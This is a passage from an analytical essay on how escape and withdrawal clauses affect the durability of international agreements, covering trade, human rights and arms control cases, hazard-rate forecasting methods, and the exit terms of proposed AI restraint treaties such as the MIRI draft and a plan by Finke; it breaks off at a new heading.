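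The model also takes the political pressure on a government as given. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* questions this assumption, including for escape clauses. If firms know that a government can lawfully suspend a tariff cut, they have more reason to lobby for a suspension, so the clause may create some of the pressure it was meant to relieve.

### What governments have paid to escape

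The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) absorbed in 1995, gave members several ways to escape their commitments. Under its safeguard clause, a member could restrict imports that were seriously injuring its producers, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation. Under its antidumping rules, a member could put extra duties on goods that foreign firms sold at less than fair value, and it owed no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used the safeguard clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. As the model predicts, governments far more often used the rules that required no compensation.

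The record of compensation and retaliation under the safeguard clause fits the model less well. Helfer describes research by Krzysztof Pelc which found that both declined until they were trivial. Governments instead had to show that their circumstances met set criteria, and other members could challenge them. When the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, other members challenged them at the WTO and won, and the United States lifted the tariffs in December 2003. Outside review may therefore be able to serve the same purpose as a penalty.

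Schropp (2010) is less satisfied. He argues that all the WTO's escape routes compensate the injured side too little, so governments break their promises too often and promise too little to begin with. *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* gives some support to the claim that they break promises too often. It found that countries that had agreed to cut tariffs in the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, received more antidumping petitions and became more likely to use antidumping duties, which took back part of what they had promised.

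Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism is an example of an escape that became too hard to use. Its members kept their currencies within agreed bands, but could negotiate a change in the central rate when a currency came under strain. Rosendorff and Milner note that members tolerated such changes less and less as they moved towards monetary union. Britain and Italy left in September 1992. In August 1993, after further attacks on their currencies, the remaining members widened most of the bands from 2.25 to 15 percent on either side, and the mechanism survived.

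### Joining and promising more

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether access to an escape clause changes what states agree to. A government can use the WTO's antidumping rules only if it has a domestic antidumping law, so they compared states with and without one. Joining the WTO also makes a state more likely to pass such a law, which would bias a simple comparison, so they modelled the adoption of the law and the trade commitments together.

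One study found that states with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted lower ceilings on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. The lower tariffs in practice matter most, because many WTO members promise ceilings far above what they charge. According to *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011), some could more than double their trade protection overnight without breaking a commitment.

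None of the three outcomes measures how long a state stays in an agreement or how long the agreement lasts. Both would be hard to test with the WTO, since almost no state has left it or GATT. Deeper promises might shorten an agreement's life, if Downs and colleagues are right that the temptation to cheat grows with depth.

Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, writes that flexibility has been shown to make agreements more durable, citing 2005 articles by Koremenos, on fixed terms, and Rosendorff. But Koremenos did not test durability, and Rosendorff's result comes mainly from a formal model.

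Kucik's own data, on 330 trade agreements since 1960, help explain why such a test is difficult. Industries that compete with imports want escape clauses, and exporters want rules that bind foreign governments, so the mix of industries in a country predicts how flexible its agreements are. For example, Turkey signed trade agreements with Slovakia and Hungary in 1998. Both agreements required tariffs on industrial goods to be abolished within three years, but the Slovak one restricted the use of all the common escape clauses, while the Hungarian one restricted only two. Hungary imported three times as much from Turkey as Slovakia did and had more producers to protect. Both agreements ended in 2004, when Slovakia and Hungary joined the European Union. A dataset would show that they lasted equally long despite very different escape clauses, but the reason they ended had nothing to do with those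 clauses.

### Suspending human rights in an emergency

Three major human rights treaties let governments suspend some obligations, which lawyers call derogation. They are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human rights conventions. Under the Covenant, a government can do this only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It must tell the other parties which rights it is suspending and why, and when the suspension will end. It may never suspend certain protections, such as the ban on torture.

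Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, collected 586 derogations by 33 states. Peru alone filed 264, partly because its constitution limits each state of emergency to sixty days. The researchers also identified 1,193 country-years from 1977 to 2007 in which a party to at least one treaty was experiencing an emergency. Governments derogated in about 20 percent of them.

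The odds of derogating were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies as for other states, and about twice as high in countries where courts could rule on the executive's actions. The two features seem to work together, since stable democracies without such courts had only about a seventh of the odds of those with them. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues conclude that governments derogate to gain time from their own voters and judges. A public notice that limits freedom of assembly in one region for twelve months makes the restriction easier to accept and gives critics a deadline to enforce. A government that nobody can hold to account has little reason to file a notice before violating the treaty.

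Some suspensions shrank as the danger receded. Turkey suspended several rights in ten southeastern provinces in August 1990, restored them in some provinces in early 1991, and by May 1992 was suspending only one right in the rest. Others lasted much longer, such as Israel's derogation, which began in 1991 and was still in place when the study ended. Neither democracy nor strong courts reliably predicted shorter suspensions, but more political violence was associated with longer ones.

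Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, Neumayer found that between 1981 and 2008 autocracies violated more rights during derogations, including rights that the Covenant does not allow them to suspend. He found no significant increase in violations by democracies. The kinds of states that derogate can also change. *Pandemic Pass?* reports that the states that derogated during COVID-19 were not mainly the strong democracies that the earlier study would predict.

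These studies measure which states suspend obligations, for how long, and what they do in the meantime. They do not test whether suspension keeps states in a treaty, and the Covenant could not be used to test this because it has no withdrawal clause. The American convention has one, and Trinidad and Tobago and Venezuela both left it after using derogations, so using an escape clause does not guarantee that a state will stay.

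### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Its original targets were modest. Industrialized countries had to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s, and developing countries had ten more years. Scientists soon found that the damage was worse than the negotiators had assumed.

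Under Article 2 of the protocol, the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers in a few steps:

1. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. A party proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, which since 1992 has had to include majorities of both developing and industrialized countries.
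4. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. A government that objects has no right to opt out, so its only lawful way to avoid the new limit is to leave the protocol.

In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to eliminate the original CFCs by 2000 instead of just halving them. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialized countries up to 1996. They made both changes by consensus, but the possibility of a vote weakened the position of any government that wanted to hold out.

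Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1990 meeting produced both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect for all parties in March 1991, while the amendment took effect in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it by then. The United States took six years to ratify a 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals that warm the climate.

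No state has left the Montreal Protocol, and its members have eliminated almost all production of the chemicals it originally covered. The adjustment procedure probably lengthened the protocol's effective life, because a treaty that only halved CFC use would soon have been inadequate, and its members would have had to negotiate a replacement. But it is impossible to tell from one successful treaty how much the procedure contributed. Chemical companies developed profitable substitutes and richer members paid for much of the transition in poorer ones, which made tighter limits cheaper to meet and gave governments less reason to leave over them. The protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed outside.

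The protocol also has an escape clause. Industrialized countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but could request yearly exemptions for critical uses. A technical panel reviewed each request, and the parties decided on the amount. The United States received an exemption of about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, more than a third of its original use. Its last exemption, for 2016, was below 250 tonnes.

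### The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty

The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty shows what can happen when every member must approve any change. It set equal limits for two groups of states, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect, and by 1999 three of its former members belonged to NATO.

In 1996 the parties agreed to loosen the limits on Russian forces near some of Russia's borders. A more thorough revision in 1999 replaced the limits for the two groups with limits for each country, but all thirty parties had to ratify it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Only four states ever ratified the revision.

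Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007 and stopped admitting inspectors. The treaty gave parties a right to withdraw but not to suspend, so Russia in effect invented its own escape clause, with no penalty and no end date. Russia never resumed compliance.

A majority vote would probably not have saved the treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol mostly wanted the same outcome and disagreed about speed and cost. Any change in the European limits, however, would have made some states stronger relative to others, and Russia would not have accepted limits that NATO's members could impose by outvoting it. Rivals can still make narrower changes by mutual consent. New START, for example, let a joint commission change technical provisions without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

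### Which lapses can a treaty survive?

An escape clause works as Rosendorff and Milner describe only if a lapse is visible, limited and reversible. Visibility lets the other parties distinguish a government that is using the clause from one that is cheating. In their model, the international organization must tell members whether a government has borne the penalty, but it does not need to punish anyone. Atmospheric measurements help make violations of the Montreal Protocol visible. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen back by 2019.

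Limits on scope and duration keep a temporary escape from becoming permanent. The model assumes that each escape lasts one period and that a government must pay again for another. In practice, such limits can easily fail, as they did when governments renewed their suspensions of human rights year after year.

Reversibility is the hardest condition to meet in arms control. A government can lower a tariff again, and the trading partner's losses largely stop. A weapon that a state develops during a lapse remains available afterwards, as does the knowledge of how to build it. In the tariff example, the partner loses 6 units from one year's escape. If it instead lost 6 units that year and every year after, the total would be 60 units at the same discount rate, twice what the escaping government gains by escaping in a crisis. No penalty that government would accept could make up for the partner's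 loss.

Rosendorff and Milner point out that the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and most of the SALT agreements had no escape clause. They suggest this is because unexpected domestic pressure matters less in arms control than in trade. But the naval limits ended in the 1930s after power shifted within Japan, which counts against this explanation. A better one may be that a lapse in arms control is hard to reverse. The same would be true of AI if a developer could keep what it had built during a suspension.

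The London Naval Treaty of 1930 contained a partial escape clause. If an outside power's shipbuilding threatened a party's security, that party could exceed its limits on smaller warships after announcing the size of the increase and the reasons for it. The other parties could then build in proportion. This kept the balance between the parties without relying on anyone to scrap the new ships later, but it gave up some of the restraint they had agreed to.

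## How can these records be turned into a forecast?

Nobody has measured how much withdrawal and escape clauses lengthen a treaty's life, so a forecast has to start from how often comparable agreements have ended. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past agreements similar to the one in question.
2. Decide what counts as failure.
3. Estimate a hazard rate from the class.
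4. Project that rate forward.
5. Adjust for ways in which the new agreement differs from the class.

### From a list of endings to a yearly rate

The simplest estimate of the hazard rate uses the same division that gave 7 percent a year for alliances:

h = endings ÷ agreement-years

The thirteen arms control agreements between rivals were in force for a combined 388 years, and twelve of them ended, so they ended at a rate of 3.1 percent a year. Rush–Bagot accounts for 209 of those years, and without it the rate is 6.7 percent. The group's median duration of 15 years gives a third estimate, 4.6 percent a year (h = ln 2 ÷ median), which fits the group best. At that rate, 63 percent of agreements would last past ten years, 25 percent past thirty and 10 percent past fifty. The actual shares were 62, 23 and 8 percent.

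The estimate of 3.1 percent a year rests on so few endings that chance alone makes it quite uncertain. A standard 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 5.4 percent a year, so the chance of lasting fifty years could be from 7 to 45 percent.

The definition of failure can matter just as much. Leeds and Savun's alliances ended at about 7 percent a year if every ending counts, 4.6 percent if only violations and renegotiations count, and 2.7 percent if only violations do. Where several kinds of ending compete and each has a constant rate, the chance that an agreement has ended in way k by age t is

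Fₖ(t) = (hₖ ÷ h) × (1 − exp(−ht))

Here h is the combined rate of all endings. For the alliances, the formula gives about a 20 percent chance of violation within ten years.

A definition of failure also has to cover parties that leave and later return. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and finds that they are often temporary. A four-year interruption is more serious in a weapons treaty than in a statistical bureau, because it may give the state enough time to build the weapon.

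### Projecting a constant risk

If the hazard rate stays the same at every age, the survival function is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The three rates below roughly match what Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found for international organizations in the calm 1980s, the unsettled 1990s and the wartime 1940s.

| Hazard per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (calm) | 95% | 86% | 78% | 61% | 139 years |
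| 2% (unsettled) | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% | 35 years |
| 3.4% (wartime) | 71% | 36% | 18% | 3% | 20 years |

The three rates give fairly similar forecasts for the first ten years but very different ones for a century, so a small error in the rate matters much more in a long forecast.

Raising the survival figure to the power r adjusts it for a feature with a hazard ratio of r. A feature that halved a 2 percent annual hazard would lift the fifty-year figure from 37 to 61 percent. But if most agreements in the reference class already have the feature, the class's rate reflects it, and adjusting for it counts it twice. Most of the hazard ratios reported for treaties are also only associations.

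### Why the risk can seem to fall with age

International organizations end less often once they are a few decades old, so constant risk looks wrong for them as a group. Each organization's own risk may still be constant, though, if some face higher risks than others. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) explains how, using examples such as released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Perhaps each prisoner gradually reforms. But the same pattern would appear if some had reformed before release and the rest never would, because the unreformed would soon return to prison and drop out of the group at risk.

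Suppose that half of all new agreements are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 5 percent. The share still alive is then

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.005t) + ½ exp(−0.05t)

| Age | Still alive | Sturdy share of survivors | Observed hazard per year | Alive if all had the average hazard (2.75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.8% | 100% |
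| 10 | 78% | 61% | 2.3% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | 71% | 1.8% | 58% |
| 50 | 43% | 90% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 100 | 31% | 99% | 0.5% | 6% |

The observed hazard falls by two-thirds over fifty years, although no individual agreement becomes safer. The mixed and uniform groups are almost indistinguishable at age ten, so a forecaster with only a short record cannot tell which kind of population the agreements come from. At age fifty, the mixed group has nearly twice as many survivors.

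The shape of the curve doesn't show whether treaties strengthen with age or the weaker ones just end sooner, either. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) shows that the falling early-life risk in a standard model of mortality can come entirely from differences between individuals whose own risks are fixed. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Ord suggests distinguishing the two explanations by inspecting each object closely or running repeated trials on a single one. Neither is easy with treaties, though an agreement that gets through several similar crises with less difficulty each time would be some evidence of strengthening.

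Helping a weak agreement through its first twenty years could make it last if agreements grow stronger with age. But if risk falls over time because weak agreements end early and stronger ones remain, the weak agreement will be as fragile at twenty as it was at the start.

Sorting can only lower the observed hazard over time, because the riskiest members of a group leave fastest. It cannot explain Bennett's finding that alliances become more likely to dissolve with age. If that finding is right, the risk to a typical alliance rises even faster than the observed hazard.

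### What twenty years of survival should teach an observer

An observer who does not know whether a particular agreement is sturdy can use the same arithmetic. Each year of survival is slightly more likely if the agreement is sturdy, and the evidence accumulates:

odds of being sturdy after t years = starting odds × exp[(0.05 − 0.005)t]

Once an agreement has lasted twenty years, the odds that it is sturdy have grown by a factor of about 2.5, so an observer who began at 50 percent should now be 71 percent confident that it is. That observer should put the chance of it lasting another thirty years at 68 percent, compared with 54 percent for a new agreement. An observer who initially thought only one agreement in five was sturdy should be 38 percent confident after twenty years, and should put the chance of another thirty at 47 percent.

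Surviving twenty years of peace is much weaker evidence that an agreement is durable. Suppose fragile agreements face most of their risk in wars, and in peacetime have a hazard of only 1 percent a year. An observer who began 50 percent confident that an agreement was durable should then be just 52 percent confident after twenty years of peace. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that older organizations were no safer in the First World War, as one would expect if long survival in peacetime is a poor guide to how an organization will do in a war.

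### When every party has to stay

If an agreement fails as soon as any essential party leaves, and the parties' decisions are independent, their exit risks add up:

S(t) = exp[−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)t]

If an agreement depends on one party that has a 2 percent risk of leaving each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting fifty years. With two such parties the chance falls to 14 percent, and with three it falls to 5 percent. For an agreement that depends on two parties to have even odds of lasting fifty years, each party's yearly risk of leaving would have to be about 0.7 percent.

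This sum applies only to rates measured per party. The rates for alliances and arms control are already per agreement, so doubling them for a two-party treaty would be a mistake.

The parties' decisions may also be linked, since a war or a financial crisis can give all of them a reason to leave at once. Engineers and financial analysts often represent linked failures with the Marshall–Olkin model, in which some shocks hit one component and others hit several together, as *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) describes. *A systemic shock model for too big to fail financial institutions* (2017) builds on a simpler version, in which each bank fails from its own shock or from one that brings down every bank, whichever comes first.

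If two parties each have a total exit risk of h, of which c comes from shared shocks, and either exit ends the agreement, its hazard is 2h − c. For a given h, shared shocks therefore lower the hazard, because two exits in the same crisis end the agreement only once. But they make backup arrangements less reliable. States might set up two parallel agreements, either of which would keep the cooperation going, and a shared shock could end both. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of an annuity that pays as long as either member of a couple is alive, and note that the calculation has to change if one event could kill both.

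| Share of the 2% risk that comes from shared shocks | Two essential parties both stay for 50 years | At least one of two parallel agreements lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 60% |
| Half | 22% | 51% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

### Why endings come in clusters

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures for each decade allow a rough check on the assumption of a steady rate. Between 1910 and 2009, an average of about 1.9 percent of organizations ended each year, which implies that 39 percent should survive any fifty-year period. Multiplying the survival rates for each decade gives 29 percent for 1910 to 1959 and 54 percent for 1960 to 2009, though this ignores differences between organizations of different ages. A forecast based on the century's average would have overestimated survival in the first half and underestimated it in the second.

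It is therefore better to forecast the shocks separately. If the hazard is 0.5 percent in a calm year and 3.4 percent in a wartime year, an organization has a 78 percent chance of surviving fifty calm years. If one of the five decades is wartime, the chance falls to 58 percent, and if two are, it falls to 44 percent. A forecaster who gave these three futures probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent would put the overall chance of survival at 63 percent. Two forecasters might then disagree mostly about the chance of a major war, which they can't settle from the treaty record.

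Clustering also makes statistical results look more precise than they are. Imagine 100 organizations entering a decade with a 70 percent chance of calm, in which 5 percent of them will end, and a 30 percent chance of a major war, in which 29 percent will. The expected number of endings is about 12. If the endings were independent, the actual number would nearly always be between 6 and 19. But because all the organizations face the same calm or the same war, the number will usually be close to 5 or 29, and 12 is less likely than either. The 218 endings in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data contain less information than 218 independent events would, because a handful of upheavals caused many of them.

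### Rules for when there is almost no data

Forecasters sometimes have no usable reference class and know only how long something has lasted. The oldest rule for this situation comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. If something has survived N years, and every yearly chance of failure from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it fails next year is

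1 ÷ (N + 2)

A treaty that had lasted 18 years would have a 5 percent chance of ending in the next year.

One flaw is that the answer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), describe two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. The first treats the decade as one trial and finds a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not depend on the unit. If S events occurred during a fixed observation period T, the chance of none in the next t years is

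(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

The choice of rule matters less as more events are recorded. In an example using large earthquakes in Chile, data on the last three give a 38 percent chance of no further one by 2030 under a variant of this formula, and 24 percent under Laplace's rule applied to months. With data on all fourteen since 1906, the variant gives 44 percent and Laplace's rule, applied to years, gives 40 percent. For the thirteen arms control agreements between rivals, with twelve endings in 388 years, the formula gives an agreement a 21 percent chance of lasting fifty years, the same as a constant 3.1 percent chance of ending each year.

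Both versions still have the more serious flaw, which is that Laplace's rule gives a new agreement a 50 percent chance of failing in its first year, far above the rate for any class of treaty. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in 2003 the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50 percent chance of collapsing within a year. The post proposes using reference classes to choose a realistic first-year chance, 1/M. (Its printed formula, 1/(N + M + 2), where N is the number of years survived so far, makes that chance slightly too low and should be 1/(N + M).) Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how to use the same method to forecast when developers will build artificial general intelligence.

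With M set at 50, a new agreement has a 2 percent chance of failing in its first year and a 49 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If the annual risk were known to be a constant 2 percent, the chance of lasting fifty years would be 36 percent. The modified rule gives a higher chance because it allows for the possibility that the true risk is far lower than 2 percent, and each year of survival makes a low risk more likely.

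### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar rule by a different route. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50 percent chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case the Wall would last between a third as long again and three times as long again, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. In general, Gott's rule gives the chance that something will last at least Y times its present age again as

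1 ÷ (1 + Y)

This is the same as Sevilla and Erdil's formula when no events have occurred. It gives every treaty even odds of doubling its age.

Caves, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), argues that both of the usual derivations are wrong. It is true that half of a random sample of things are in the first half of their lives. But this says nothing about one particular thing once its age is known. At that point the forecast should come from what is known about lifespans, with the lifespans already exceeded ruled out:

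chance of lasting Y times its age a again = S((1 + Y)a) ÷ S(a)

This matches Gott's rule at every age only if lifespans have no characteristic scale. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs, six of which were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of those six, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six died before reaching twice their age, so Caves would have won every bet.

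Monton and Kierland defend Gott's rule in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been erupting for minutes and another that has been erupting for years. They argue that the visitor should expect the second to continue for longer. They also think it unfair to read Gott's rule as universal, since he accepts that actual data on lifespans should override it. The philosopher Elliott Sober would make no forecast without such data, a position they find hard to maintain in practice.

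Both sides agree that data on lifespans come first, and such data exist for treaties. Of the thirteen arms control agreements between rivals, ten lasted more than five years, eight more than ten, four more than twenty, and only Rush–Bagot more than forty. Gott's rule predicts a 50 percent chance of doubling at each age, but the actual shares that doubled from five, ten and twenty years were 80, 50 and 25 percent. The sample is tiny, but a roughly constant risk of ending each year would produce this kind of decline.

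Gott's rule can nonetheless do well in tests. Of 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running when Gott published his argument in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95 percent ranges. Ord explains this with human lifespans. If one estimates every year that a person will live as many more years as they have already lived, exactly half of the estimates over their lifetime will be too high and half too low. But the estimates will be far too low for infants and far too high for the very old.

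The Lindy effect is the broader tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Its name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians supposedly discussed how long careers would last. Nassim Taleb, who popularized the idea, linked it to things that grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that uncertainty about the hazard is enough to produce it. If the hazard is constant but could equally be anything between 0 and K, then

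S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) ÷ Kt

With K at 10 percent, 20 percent of agreements last fifty years and 10 percent last a hundred, so an agreement that reaches fifty has even odds of reaching a hundred. The effect can appear even when each object's risk is rising, unless it rises exponentially, like an elderly person's risk of death. The effect persists only if the risk might be arbitrarily close to zero. In the earlier mix of sturdy and fragile agreements, no agreement has a risk below 0.5 percent, so the benefit of age fades once nearly all the fragile ones have ended.

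A big enough war or change of regime could probably end any treaty, so the risk of ending is unlikely to be close to zero for any of them. The Lindy effect therefore gives some reason to trust a fifty-year-old treaty more than a new one, but little reason to expect the older one to last for centuries.

### How much the choice of reference class matters

The table below applies a constant hazard rate to each of five of the groups covered so far. Most of these rates count planned expiry and replacement as endings.

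| Reference class | Hazard per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organizations (Debre and Dijkstra) | 1.1% | 90% | 72% | 58% |
| United States agreements (Nyarko) | 1.3% | 88% | 68% | 52% |
| All 20 prominent arms control agreements | 2.3% | 79% | 50% | 32% |
| Arms control between rivals | 4.6% | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| Two-member alliances (Leeds and Savun) | 7% | 50% | 12% | 3% |

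The fifty-year figure ranges from 58 to 3 percent, depending on the reference class. Few refinements to the later steps could change a forecast as much. A forecaster should therefore choose a class based on what would cause the new agreement to end, rather than on its form, such as whether it has a secretariat.

When two classes both seem plausible, the forecaster should average their survival probabilities, not their hazard rates. Giving equal weight to international organizations and arms control between rivals produces a 34 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Averaging the hazard rates first would give 24 percent, which is too low because it ignores the possibility that the agreement belongs entirely to the safer class. Ten years without failure should raise the weight on the safer class only from 50 percent to 59, so a bad initial choice of weights will take a long time to correct.

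## What do proposed AI restraint agreements say about duration and exit?

No government has signed an AI restraint agreement, so the only terms to study are those in proposals. The most complete proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's text and a commentary on each article.

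### The MIRI draft

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research into better training methods, and the limits would not stay effective for long without that ban.

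The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project, but they leave the exact conditions open.

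An executive council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus, so either government could keep the halt in place by refusing to relax it.

### Leaving under Article XV

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and adds a supreme-interests clause. A state that wanted to leave would go through these steps:

1. It decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The article does not require it to name those events, as the ABM Treaty did.
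2. It gives 12 months' notice to the coalition's technical body, which is longer than the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties required.
3. During those months it hands over or permanently disables its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones, while inspectors check that it will be unable to build dangerous AI.
4. After it leaves, it remains exposed to "protective actions" under Article XII if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

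Protective actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should try sanctions and similar measures first. A state that takes protective action must publicly explain it and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of chips goes further than any earlier withdrawal clause they readily found. It would prevent a state from doing as North Korea did and leaving with what it had built as a member. They also admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme, and that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work.

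Article XV comes close to prohibiting exit. A government normally leaves an agreement to escape the burden of complying, but one that left under Article XV would still be unable to build advanced AI and would also lose goodwill and its chips. Leaving lawfully would always be worse for it than staying. A government determined to build advanced AI would have to break the agreement, and one that only wanted to wait out a temporary problem would have no reason to leave. The clause might therefore prevent opportunistic exits, but it would not provide the lawful way out that withdrawal clauses usually offer.

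The penalties would also be hardest to apply to China and the United States, the two states that matter most. The council can find a violation only by consensus, and Article III makes no exception for a member that is accused of one or has given notice of withdrawal. If either state left and kept its chips, the other could impose sanctions or take protective action on its own judgment. But strikes on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the threat might not be believed.

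Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives to force. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running, or countries could move important data centres to third states, which could confiscate them. These arrangements would make breaking the agreement less useful, but each government would have to make its AI industry depend on its rival from the start, and perhaps neither would accept that.

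### How the MIRI draft could change

The head of the technical body could change the computing limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either council member could veto it.

The council could also amend the main text by consensus, and Article XIV does not require other parties to ratify the amendment. Under the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, by contrast, all parties can vote. A government outside the council that disliked an amendment to the MIRI agreement could only recommend changes or leave, and it would lose its chips if it left.

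The council would hold a review conference for all parties every three years. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's usual five years because AI changes quickly, and they think it may need to be even shorter. The agreement would not expire if a conference failed, so these reviews would not create the renewal deadlines that make fixed-term treaties fragile.

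*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and makes most decisions by majority vote. Majority voting would reduce the risk of deadlock, but the council could tighten the limits over the objections of the United States or China, and an essential party that was outvoted might leave. The two-member council avoids that problem, but its limits could become outdated if the United States and China cannot agree on new ones.

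### A five-year term

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to duration. It considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training computation. Finke assumes that they cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for gradually raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A party that wanted the limits to lapse would only have to withhold its consent. An agreement with such a short term would need very reliable renewal to last as long as an indefinite one. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of parties might be enough, which would help only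 if the subset included every essential party. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would use its last years to prepare for rapid development.

The plan is attractive because governments would not have to define safety before they sign. Finke shows how hard it would be to define. In one trial, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first test would have relaxed the limits too early. Other conditions could be manipulated. For example, if the limits could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them in place could cause an incident.

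Finke would allow withdrawal after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up with the leaders and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when work began would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

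The four months in Finke's agreement protect a party that leaves because of an outsider, while the 12 months in the MIRI draft protect the parties that stay. If the United States left Finke's agreement to get ahead of China, China would have only four months to respond before the United States could use the data centres it already had.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty had a withdrawal clause, as Finke's own survey records, and Japan used it to leave.

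A treaty without an exit clause would leave states to argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks the rise of an AI power outside the treaty might qualify. But the Vienna Convention requires the change to have been unforeseen, and negotiators who had discussed this danger could hardly claim that it was.

### Pauses that start later

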